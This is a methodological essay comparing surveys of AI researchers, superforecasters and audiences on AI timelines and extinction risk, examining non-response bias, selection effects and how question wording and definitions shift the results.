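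Field's survey also included an experiment in which each respondent read one of four randomly chosen texts and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly on average, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference between texts. Reading one short passage is also very different from working in the field for years.

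### Frontier companies and universities

In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents in industry and in universities gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment, 5%, and the same median for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes. But "industry" covers everyone from bank analysts to engineers at the companies building the most capable models. If people at those few companies answered differently, the industry median might not show it.

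Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, looked separately at frontier companies, which they define as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 people, including seven researchers at frontier companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. The interviews were about an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI until the process no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

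The frontier researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. One PhD student, for example, doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance. Most of those who showed little concern about the risks were academics.

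Interviewees offered several explanations for the divide:

- Researchers at frontier companies had watched AI improve at first hand and had seen earlier predictions of its limits fail.
- Their managers encouraged them to discuss these scenarios, whereas an academic who raised them risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".
- "Deep believers" often left universities to join the companies.
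- The companies depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what their technology will do.

If the first explanation is right, the companies' researchers are better informed, and if the last is right, they are less reliable. The third is the selection problem again, since believers who move from a university to a company raise the level of belief at the company and lower it at the university. People who had left frontier companies held mixed views, which fits any of these explanations.

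The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how many people hold each view. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants. Field alone devised the categories for the analysis, and an AI system, Claude, sorted the interviewees' positions for the comparisons between groups. The interviewees discussed the automation of AI research instead of giving a probability of extinction, so their answers do not contradict the equal medians in ESPAI.

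### Region of undergraduate study

In the 2016 ESPAI, forecasts differed far more by region than by citation count. Grace and colleagues put the combined forecast for HLMI at 30 years for respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America. In the two countries with the most respondents, the medians were 28 years for China and 76 years for the United States. Grace and colleagues used place of undergraduate study as a proxy for country of origin, and many of the Asian respondents had since moved elsewhere to study or work.

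The gap was much smaller by 2023, when respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. The 2016 comparison group contained only North Americans, but that difference is unlikely to explain a fall from 44 years to 11.

Respondents who expected an earlier date were not consistently more pessimistic about the outcome. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10% among respondents who had studied in Asia and 5% among those from North America and Europe. But on the long-run impact question, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all regions, and the median for "extremely good" was 15% in the Asian group and 10% elsewhere.

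The interviews by Field and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite about timing. A professor from China told them that readers on Weibo, a Chinese social network, considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away. But a person can expect machines to match human workers soon and still doubt that the machines will improve themselves explosively. Weibo readers are also a very different group from researchers who publish at leading AI conferences.

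### Domain experts and superforecasters

Someone who suspects that specialists are too close to their subject might prefer forecasts from skilled outsiders. Superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with specialists in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats.

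Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and participants debated again and submitted new forecasts.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so on distant questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting the other forecasters' answers.

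The two groups still disagreed at the end. The tournament report gives these median probabilities for the period to 2100:

| Event | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction from any cause six times as likely. Individual answers differed far more than the two groups did. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th and 95th percentiles for extinction from AI were about one in a million and 37%.

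The gap between the experts and the superforecasters remained after months of discussion, which suggests that the groups weighed the same arguments differently. If the experts had simply known more facts, discussion should have closed much of the gap. Selection is one possible reason for the difference, since the experts had chosen to work on these risks. Selection may also have shaped the superforecasters' views. They earned their reputation on short-term questions, where assuming that little will change is often right, and that habit may be a poor guide to a technology without precedent.

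The institute later checked forecasts on 38 of the tournament's short-term questions against what had happened. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to do better than simply predicting no change. Both groups also underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. Experts had given the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters.

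This is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more on the pace of AI, but it does not settle who is right about extinction. A person could foresee that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as it did in 2025, and still be wrong about the risk of extinction. Across all participants, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried people were about long-term risks.

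LEAP compares experts and superforecasters on more recent questions, but with a different mix of experts. *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, of whom 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. It also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Economists and think-tank staff made up 57% of the experts, so the median LEAP expert is not a typical AI researcher.

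On some questions about serious harm, LEAP's superforecasters are more worried than its experts. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

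Superforecasters therefore do not dismiss harm from AI in general. The pattern most likely differs because a disaster that kills 50 people, unlike human extinction, has many precedents. But the LEAP survey also took place more than three years after the tournament and used different experts, and either change could have contributed.

### Selection and wording at a Harvard event

A difference between surveys is especially hard to interpret when both the respondents and the question differ. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and a co-author of the book, on stage and put counterarguments to him. Of about 180 audience members, 89 completed surveys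 both before and after the talk.

Before the talk, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range, and the mean was about 50%. The question came from the 2023 ESPAI, where the median was 5% and the mean 16%. But Kestin and Soares added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". They also asked respondents to choose from seven probability ranges, while AI Impacts let them enter any number.

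The added instruction rules out futures in which governments step in, so the same person could consistently give a higher answer to the Harvard question than to ESPAI's. Suppose someone's answers matched the medians, 50% for Harvard and 5% for ESPAI. Even if intervention removed the danger completely, that person would have to think there was at most a 10% chance of companies going unimpeded, because 10% of 50% is 5%. Few people are likely to be so confident that governments will act. With the means of 50% and 16%, the limit rises to about one in three, which is easier to believe. The wording could therefore explain a substantial part of the gap between the means, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between the medians.

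Another question on the Harvard survey kept its original wording, so it shows the effect of selection more clearly. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 70% of 1,001 American voters in July 2023. AI advanced a great deal between those polls and the talk, which may explain some of the difference. But people who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are also likely to be unusually worried.

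The event also allowed a small test of whether hearing the arguments raises concern. After the talk, the median answer was in the 60–80% range, and the mean had risen by six percentage points. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that heard a different talk, so they could not tell persuasion from social pressure to agree with the speaker. Even if persuasion caused the whole increase, it was much smaller than the 34 points by which the audience's mean exceeded the ESPAI figure before the talk.

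## Who replies and who does not

AI Impacts and the UCL team invited researchers based on their publications, which avoids the self-selection of the Harvard audience. But each researcher still decided whether to reply, and in both surveys the great majority did not.

### What the missing answers could hide

Organisers want to know what share of everyone they invited holds a view, but they only see the share among those who replied. If r is the response rate, then

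population share = r × share among respondents + (1 − r) × share among non-respondents.

About 15% of the people invited to the 2023 ESPAI replied. Their median answer was 5%, so at least half of them gave 5% or more. If exactly half did, they make up 0.15 × 50% = 7.5% of everyone invited. The share of all invitees who would answer 5% or more could therefore be anywhere from 7.5%, if no non-respondent would, to 7.5% + 85% = 92.5%, if every non-respondent would.

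The range is even wider for the UCL survey. The team analysed answers from about 4% of the people it invited, and about 3% of those named existential risk as their main worry. That is about 0.12% of everyone invited, so the share among all invitees could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96.1%, depending on how the other 96% would have answered.

Nobody believes the extremes, but the replies alone cannot rule them out. Rearranging the formula shows what the error depends on:

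error = (1 − r) × (share among respondents − share among non-respondents).

A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who reply and the people who don't have the same views. A survey with a 60% response rate and a 20-point gap between the two groups is off by 8 points, while one with a 15% response rate and a 5-point gap is off by only about 4. When Grace (2024) presented the ESPAI results online in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter objected that leading medical journals want response rates above 60%. A minimum response rate limits how large the error can be, but it doesn't show how much the two groups differ.

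Few large surveys of researchers get response rates near 60%. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, and which predicted about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Only 348 of 30,570 researchers, or about 1%, replied to the survey for IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025). By these standards 15% is good and 4% is not unusual, but neither is high enough to show that the respondents are representative. The case for either survey therefore rests on indirect evidence that non-respondents think much as respondents do, and AI Impacts has gathered far more of it than the UCL team.

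### The invitation

AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they replied to its 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so sceptics who did not know that the survey asked about extinction could not decline for that reason.

Some recipients probably knew what the survey was about before they decided whether to reply. The emails named some of the organisers and their institutions and linked to earlier rounds, which had attracted a lot of publicity. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including those of MIRI and Oxford University, and one version with none. Each combination drew replies from 8–9% of recipients before reminders. AI Impacts concedes that this was not a careful experiment. It also measured only how many people replied, not which people. If the MIRI logo had attracted ten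 worried researchers and put off ten sceptics, the response rate would have stayed the same.

In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see up to three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Some may have left for the reason Dietterich gave, that the questions took an existential-risk perspective. If all 492 had answered and given "extremely bad" outcomes less than a 5% chance, the share giving 5% or more would have been 49% instead of 58%, and the median would have dropped to just below 5%.

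In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who never opened the survey a link for explaining why, and only twelve used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from systemic problems. AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that motives like these account for even 10% of non-respondents. If they did account for 10%, and all those people would have answered below 5% while the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share answering 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%.

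### Payment and reminders

Payment gives people a reason to reply that is unrelated to their views. AI Impacts offered $50 to one pilot group in 2023 and nothing to another. The paid group replied substantially more often, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, so $50 was generous. The payment probably drew in some people with no interest in the long-run future, but it may also have tilted the sample towards students and junior academics, for whom the money matters more.

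AI Impacts also sent at least four reminders. In 2022, repeated reminders roughly doubled the response rate, from 8–9% to 17%. Someone who answers only after several emails is unlikely to be an enthusiast. Still, payment and reminders don't reveal what the remaining 85% think.

Even people who have answered such a survey before usually do not answer the next one. When Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 respondents from the 2016 ESPAI, only 84 (24%) replied. The other 268 had not objected to the questions strongly enough to refuse the first time, so many of them probably lacked time. But some may have changed their minds about taking part. Scientific American reports that Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, completed the 2023 survey and later regretted it because he thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction.

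### Skipped questions and dropout

The 2023 data almost rule out another possibility, that sceptics gave up partway through the survey or skipped the questions about catastrophe. About 95% of respondents reached the end, and nobody could continue without answering the long-run impact question. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped question. AI Impacts showed many questions to only a random part of the sample, which is why some got the small numbers of answers that critics have taken as a sign of skipping.

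AI Impacts also worked out the worst case. If the five least worried of 100 respondents left early, the true median would rank about 45th among the remaining 95, counting from the least worried, or roughly the 47th percentile. If the least worried 5% of those who stayed then skipped the extinction question, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers. In the 2023 data, the answer at both percentiles is still 5%.

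This protection is much weaker for the 2022 round, which only 73% of respondents finished. If the 27% who dropped out were the least worried respondents, the true median would be at about the 32nd percentile of the answers from those who finished. For either year, the calculation covers only people who started answering.

### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 randomly chosen respondents with 589 randomly chosen non-respondents. Four groups replied less often than others:

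- People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee.

Uneven response rates distort a survey's result only if the underrepresented group answers differently. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about one in ten of those invited. Suppose they were 7% of the sample instead of 10%, and were 30 percentage points less likely than men to give "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. Correcting the imbalance would lower the overall share of respondents giving that answer by less than one percentage point.

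For Asia, the correction would go the other way. Respondents who had studied there gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment, so a sample with more of them would show slightly more concern. The shortage of industry researchers should matter little, since their medians matched those of academics.

These comparisons can detect only differences that appear in public records. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as unconcerned ones of the same sex, region, seniority and workplace, the demographic comparison would show no bias, but the headline figure would still be too high.

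### Respondents who had thought little about the topic

In the AI Impacts survey, the median probability given for extinction or disempowerment was 5%. It was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines and had discussed them a few times at most. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey to promote a cause.

Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about the subject "a great deal", an answer that the survey illustrated with "This has been a particular interest of mine". AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who work in AI safety. Even if all of them gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, about 53% of the other respondents would still have done so.

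This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about missing sceptics, because removing enthusiasts from a sample does not add the people who never replied. A researcher who considers superintelligence science fiction has probably thought little about it, and may delete the invitation for that reason. Respondents who have thought little about the subject may also give 5% as a loose way of saying "unlikely", a problem that would remain even if everyone replied.

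### Highly cited researchers reply less often

Like ESPAI, the survey by Zhang and colleagues had a shortage of senior people. They compared their respondents with a random sample of 446 non-respondents. One of their measures was the h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.

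| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Currently enrolled in a PhD | 33% | 20% |
| Male | 91% | 89% |

The differences in h-index and academic employment remained when Zhang and colleagues held the other characteristics constant. They still saw no evidence of "concerning levels of response bias". That judgement is fair for the sample as a whole, which resembled the non-respondents in sex and region, but it is less reassuring about what eminent researchers think.

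Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the 2023 ESPAI. She told Scientific American that people without "tons of e-mail" were more likely to respond, which favours junior researchers. If invitees with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as average, their response rate was about 10%. The TOP100 response rate was higher, at 29%, but the group was very small.

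Whether this distorts the headline depends on whether eminent researchers hold different views. An appendix by Grace and colleagues gives the share of several groups who put at least 5% on "extremely bad" outcomes:

| Group in the 2023 ESPAI | Gave "extremely bad" at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
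| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 20 years in their field | 48.0% |

The figures for highly cited researchers are close to the overall figure, so giving these researchers their proper weight would hardly change it. People with long experience were somewhat less worried. But the appendix does not list group sizes, and the group with at least 10,000 citations was probably small.

The table also describes only the eminent researchers who replied. About nine in ten researchers with more than 1,000 citations are missing, so the survey could be accurate for researchers in general but wrong for the most prominent ones. Survey organisers could reduce this uncertainty by taking a small random sample of highly cited authors and personally pressing each one to reply, as Müller and Bostrom did with 17 members of the TOP100.

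### How the UCL survey compares

AI Impacts calls its own methods substantially stronger than is typical and cites the UCL survey as an example of weaker ones. It is judging a rival, so its criticisms need checking against O'Donovan and colleagues' own account. The response rates below are percentages of all the addresses each team used. AI Impacts reports 15% for its survey instead of 14% because it excludes 1,607 emails that bounced or failed.

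| | ESPAI 2023 | UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited from | Authors at six leading venues in 2022 | Authors of AI preprints from January 2020 to February 2024 |
| Addresses used | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Reminders | At least four | Two |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (16%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (13%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Used in the analysis | 2,778 (14%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |
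| Answered the headline question | 2,704 on long-run impact | 3,718 on their main worry |

AI Impacts is right about the response rate. At every stage, ESPAI kept at least twice as large a share of its invitees as the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues did. O'Donovan and colleagues defend their rate by comparing it with the 8% in a similar survey of AI scientists, but the figure they use, 7.6%, is the share of invitees who started their survey.

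It is harder to fault the UCL team's transparency about how it chose its population. O'Donovan and colleagues name the four subject categories and the dates they searched on the preprint server arXiv. They found 43,325 articles by 165,226 authors and invited a random sample from this pool. The pool includes many researchers whom ESPAI missed, such as scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it.

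AI Impacts also objects that the team apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires. The analysis does omit 1,058 of the 5,318. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. This is a research ethics rule that applies regardless of people's opinions, but they do not explain why so many people finished without clicking "yes". Even if 10% of the excluded group had named existential risk, the overall share would have risen only from 3.4% to about 5%.

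The more serious weakness is that O'Donovan and colleagues report no comparison with non-respondents, though they accept that people who answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. One sign of uneven response is that 11% of those who named a country worked in the United Kingdom and only 8% in China, which publishes far more AI research. The survey was in English and came from a British university, either of which could have contributed.

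The topic may also have affected who replied. The survey was part of a project called Public Voices in AI, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Researchers interested in AI's present effects on society may have been more willing to take part, which would have lowered the share for existential risk. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

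Karanam argues that the answers are valuable because they show how researchers perceive risk, not because they predict outcomes. This answers the objection that AI researchers are poor forecasters, but it doesn't solve the problem of non-response, which can skew a survey's estimate of how many researchers hold a worry just as easily as its estimate of their forecasts.

### How strong the selection would have to be

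In the discussion of Grace's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the problem in numbers. About 40% of ESPAI respondents gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10% chance. If such people had been three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 20%. (Among respondents, the ratio of worried to unworried people is 40 to 60. Dividing the 40 by three gives about 13 to 60, or 18%.)

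Christiano thought a threefold effect was implausibly large for a survey described as being about AI progress. Even the biggest demographic differences, such as those between academia and industry, were only about 1.5-fold. He guessed that the true share could be 30% or 50%.

The same arithmetic works for both surveys' headline results:

| Chance that worried researchers replied, compared with others | ESPAI: gave "extremely bad" at least 5% | UCL: named existential risk |
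|---|---|---|
| Three times as high | 31% | 1.2% |
| Twice as high | 41% | 1.7% |
| 1.5 times as high | 48% | 2.3% |
| The same | 58% | 3.4% |
| Half as high | 73% | 6.6% |
| A third as high | 80% | 9.6% |

"Worried" means something different in each column because the surveys asked different questions. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely as others to reply to ESPAI, correcting for this would bring its median slightly below 5%, so the exact figure is sensitive to who replied. But even if they were three times as likely to reply, almost a third of all researchers would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In the UCL survey, people whose main worry was existential risk would remain a small minority even if they had been only a third as likely to reply as everyone else.

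A direct test would be to pay a random group of invitees much more than $50 and see whether the additional respondents answer differently. AI Impacts lists this as something it could still do. A larger payment may not raise the response rate, though. Grace reports that when she offered $100 the year before, it lowered the rate if anything.

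## Which event the respondents are asked to forecast

Even if every researcher replied, two surveys could report different figures because they asked about different events. Surveys differ in how capable they require the machines to be and in how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. Some also tell respondents to assume that the machines will exist, while others do not.

### What the machines must be able to do

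Müller and Bostrom avoided familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence" so that respondents would not associate the questionnaire with a particular camp. Later organisers have used the term. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the definition of AGI used for the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute wrote another for LEAP that spring. AI Impacts asks about both HLMI and the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

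| Term | Work the machines must do | Standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | Most human professions | At least as good as a typical human | No limit |
| AGI (Summit survey) | More than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | Better than humans | Cheaper than humans |
| AGI (LEAP) | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile | At most five times the cost of human labour |
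| HLMI (ESPAI) | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| FAOL (ESPAI) | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| Superintelligence (Müller and Bostrom) | Most professions | Far better than every human | No limit |
| Superintelligence (ESPAI) | All professions | Vastly more capable or vastly cheaper than humans | See previous column |

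The ESPAI definitions of HLMI and FAOL require machines to do the widest range of work. The Summit definition allows for up to a tenth of roles that machines cannot do. Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI is the least demanding, since a machine that matched the typical accountant would count towards it even at ten times the cost.

Müller and Bostrom later thought it might have been better to define "most", which could mean most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work. Drivers, cleaners and shop assistants work in only a few professions but make up a large share of the workforce.

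LEAP's definition is stricter than the Summit's in some ways and looser in others. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants could meet LEAP's definition even if it couldn't cut hair or lay bricks. The Summit's definition includes manual work, and one attendee would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs.

The two definitions of superintelligence also differ. ESPAI's definition would include machines only slightly better than people if they were vastly cheaper. Müller and Bostrom's required machines to perform far better than people, but only in most professions.

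A stricter definition should produce a later date, other things being equal. Grace and colleagues made this point in 2017, after tightening Müller and Bostrom's definition for the first ESPAI. They changed it partly because they feared people had taken the old definition to mean a fairly low level of performance, according to AI Impacts' *Some survey results*. The dates moved as expected, from medians between 2035 and 2050 for a 50% chance in earlier surveys to a comparable figure of 2057 in the 2016 ESPAI.

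But the computer scientist Toby Walsh used the looser definition in 2017 and got slightly later dates, 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists. (Grace and colleagues call his question almost identical to theirs, but AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* shows that it asked about "most human professions".) Differences between groups of experts can therefore hide how a definition affects their forecasts.

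### Every task and every occupation

An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. AI Impacts randomly chooses which of the two each respondent forecasts. In all three surveys below, the dates for FAOL were much later:

| ESPAI round | HLMI 50% likely by | FAOL 50% likely by | Gap | HLMI 10% likely by | FAOL 10% likely by |
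|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2025 | 2036 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 2029 | 2050 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 2027 | 2037 |

In 2023, 1,714 answers went into the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 into the forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL). As a group, AI researchers expected HLMI in 24 years and FAOL in 93, although the two look like nearly the same event. Nobody answered both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves.

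Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor differ. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers several explanations and finds none fully satisfactory. It also notes that most people who report on these surveys mention only the HLMI date, although combining the two sets of answers gives 2073.

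If high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are the same event, the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is a framing effect by definition, but it is still unclear which part of the question causes it. One possible cause is an instruction, given only with HLMI, to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People forecasting FAOL could allow for a war or pandemic that halted AI research.

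The instruction probably explains little of the gap. Suppose someone thought FAOL would be 90% likely by 2116 in an undisturbed world. They would lower that to 50% only if they saw a 44% chance of a disruption that prevented FAOL throughout that period. The gap between the dates for a 10% chance is even harder to explain this way. In 2023 those dates were 4 years away for HLMI and 14 for FAOL, and few people would expect such a disruption within 4 years.

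The questions that came before FAOL are a more promising explanation. Respondents first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and gave dates for it. Someone who has just chosen 2150 for the last occupation can hardly choose 2050 for all of them. People forecasting HLMI did not have to look for the hardest case, and may have pictured more ordinary tasks. (In 2023 the most common choices for the last occupation were in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field.)

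*Some survey results* attributes the later dates to asking about specific jobs first, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of those questions from that of the FAOL wording. Walsh's survey gives some reason to doubt that asking about jobs first is enough to produce such late dates. His respondents classified 70 occupations by their risk of automation before forecasting HLMI, and their median dates were still more than 70 years earlier than the FAOL date in the 2016 ESPAI. But they were forecasting when machines could do most professions, so they could ignore the hardest ones.

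Respondents also gave late dates for jobs that AI Impacts chose itself, so having to look for the hardest job cannot be the whole explanation. In 2023 the forecasts for automating the work of surgeons and AI researchers were both later than the one for HLMI. In 2016 the median forecast for automating AI researchers' work ranged from 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe to 124 among those from North America, compared with 45 years for HLMI. The 2023 forecast for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was also later than the one for HLMI, even though HLMI is defined as covering "every task". People may give later dates whenever a question makes them think about something specific and difficult.

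Respondents may also see a real difference between tasks and occupations. A nurse takes temperatures and changes dressings, but must also decide which patient needs attention first. Researchers who think of tasks as short, well-defined exercises, like those in AI benchmarks, could expect machines to master every task long before they can replace a nurse. But deciding which patient to see first is also a task under a literal reading of the HLMI definition.

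The phrase "full automation of labor" may also make respondents think of mass unemployment and of the laws and customs that would slow the replacement of workers. Both definitions specified feasibility, not adoption, but some respondents may have overlooked this. In its questionnaire, AI Impacts (2022) invited comments on how people had interpreted the FAOL questions, so analyzing the replies could show how common such readings were.

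AI Impacts made a third, rougher estimate by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human level since they started working in it, and assuming that progress would continue at the same rate. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI. But an area such as speech recognition could reach human level decades before machines could do every job, so this similarity does not show that the HLMI date is the better one.

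An experiment could test the explanations separately. AI Impacts could give everyone the same instruction about disruption, then ask some people about FAOL without the earlier questions about specific occupations and others about HLMI after those questions. If thinking about occupations causes the gap, the HLMI dates would move towards the FAOL dates.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Surveys differ in how they define both the technology and the bad outcome. Müller and Bostrom did not explain "existential catastrophe" in their question. The question was about HLMI, but their paper presents the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence".

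The table below compares the long-run impact question in the 2023 ESPAI with the three versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question. The means and wordings come from AI Impacts, and the last column from Grace and colleagues:

| Event | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
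| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI causes the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

AI could cause extinction if people lost control of it, but also if people used it deliberately, for instance to design a deadly virus. Extinction through loss of control should therefore be less likely than extinction from AI by any cause, but respondents gave it a higher probability. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story to be more likely than the broader category that contains it.

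The medians make the effect look larger than it is. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once half of them answer at least 10%. The share who answered at least 10% was 47% for the general version of the question and 51% for the loss-of-control version, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. But the 2022 medians were also 5% and 10%, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

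Limiting the question to 100 years lowered the mean estimate only from 16.2% to 14.4%. Taken at face value, this puts almost nine tenths of the risk within the next century. That fits better with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 than with a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116, although AI could cause a catastrophe before it could do every job. Some respondents may also have paid little attention to the time limit.

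"Extremely bad" covers more outcomes than extinction or disempowerment, and respondents were asked to assume that HLMI will exist. Both should have raised the answers, yet the mean was the lowest of the four. The format may partly explain this, since respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Some may also think, like one Summit attendee, that permanent disempowerment might not be bad in itself, and so count it under a milder outcome.

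None of the four ESPAI questions is about literal extinction alone. AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover futures that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. As a result, nobody can tell how much of the median 5% refers to everyone dying. AI Impacts sees some evidence that the share is low, because a number of respondents commented on outcomes other than extinction and AI researchers often seem more concerned about other dangers. This evidence is informal, with no count of the comments, but AI Impacts warns that describing the result simply as a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

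The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows more clearly how much the definition can matter, because it asked the same people about two levels of disaster. Its domain experts gave a median probability of 12% to an AI catastrophe (one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years) by 2100. That is four times the 3% they gave to extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Superforecasters gave 2.13% to the catastrophe, between five and six times their 0.38% for extinction.

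### Conditional and unconditional questions

The long-run impact question is conditional, because respondents must assume that HLMI will exist. ESPAI's extinction-or-disempowerment question is unconditional. Someone who doubts that AI will ever become powerful enough to cause such an outcome should give a lower answer for that reason. If harm before HLMI is ignored, the two kinds of probability are related as follows:

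P(catastrophe by year T) = P(HLMI by T) × P(catastrophe by T, given HLMI by T).

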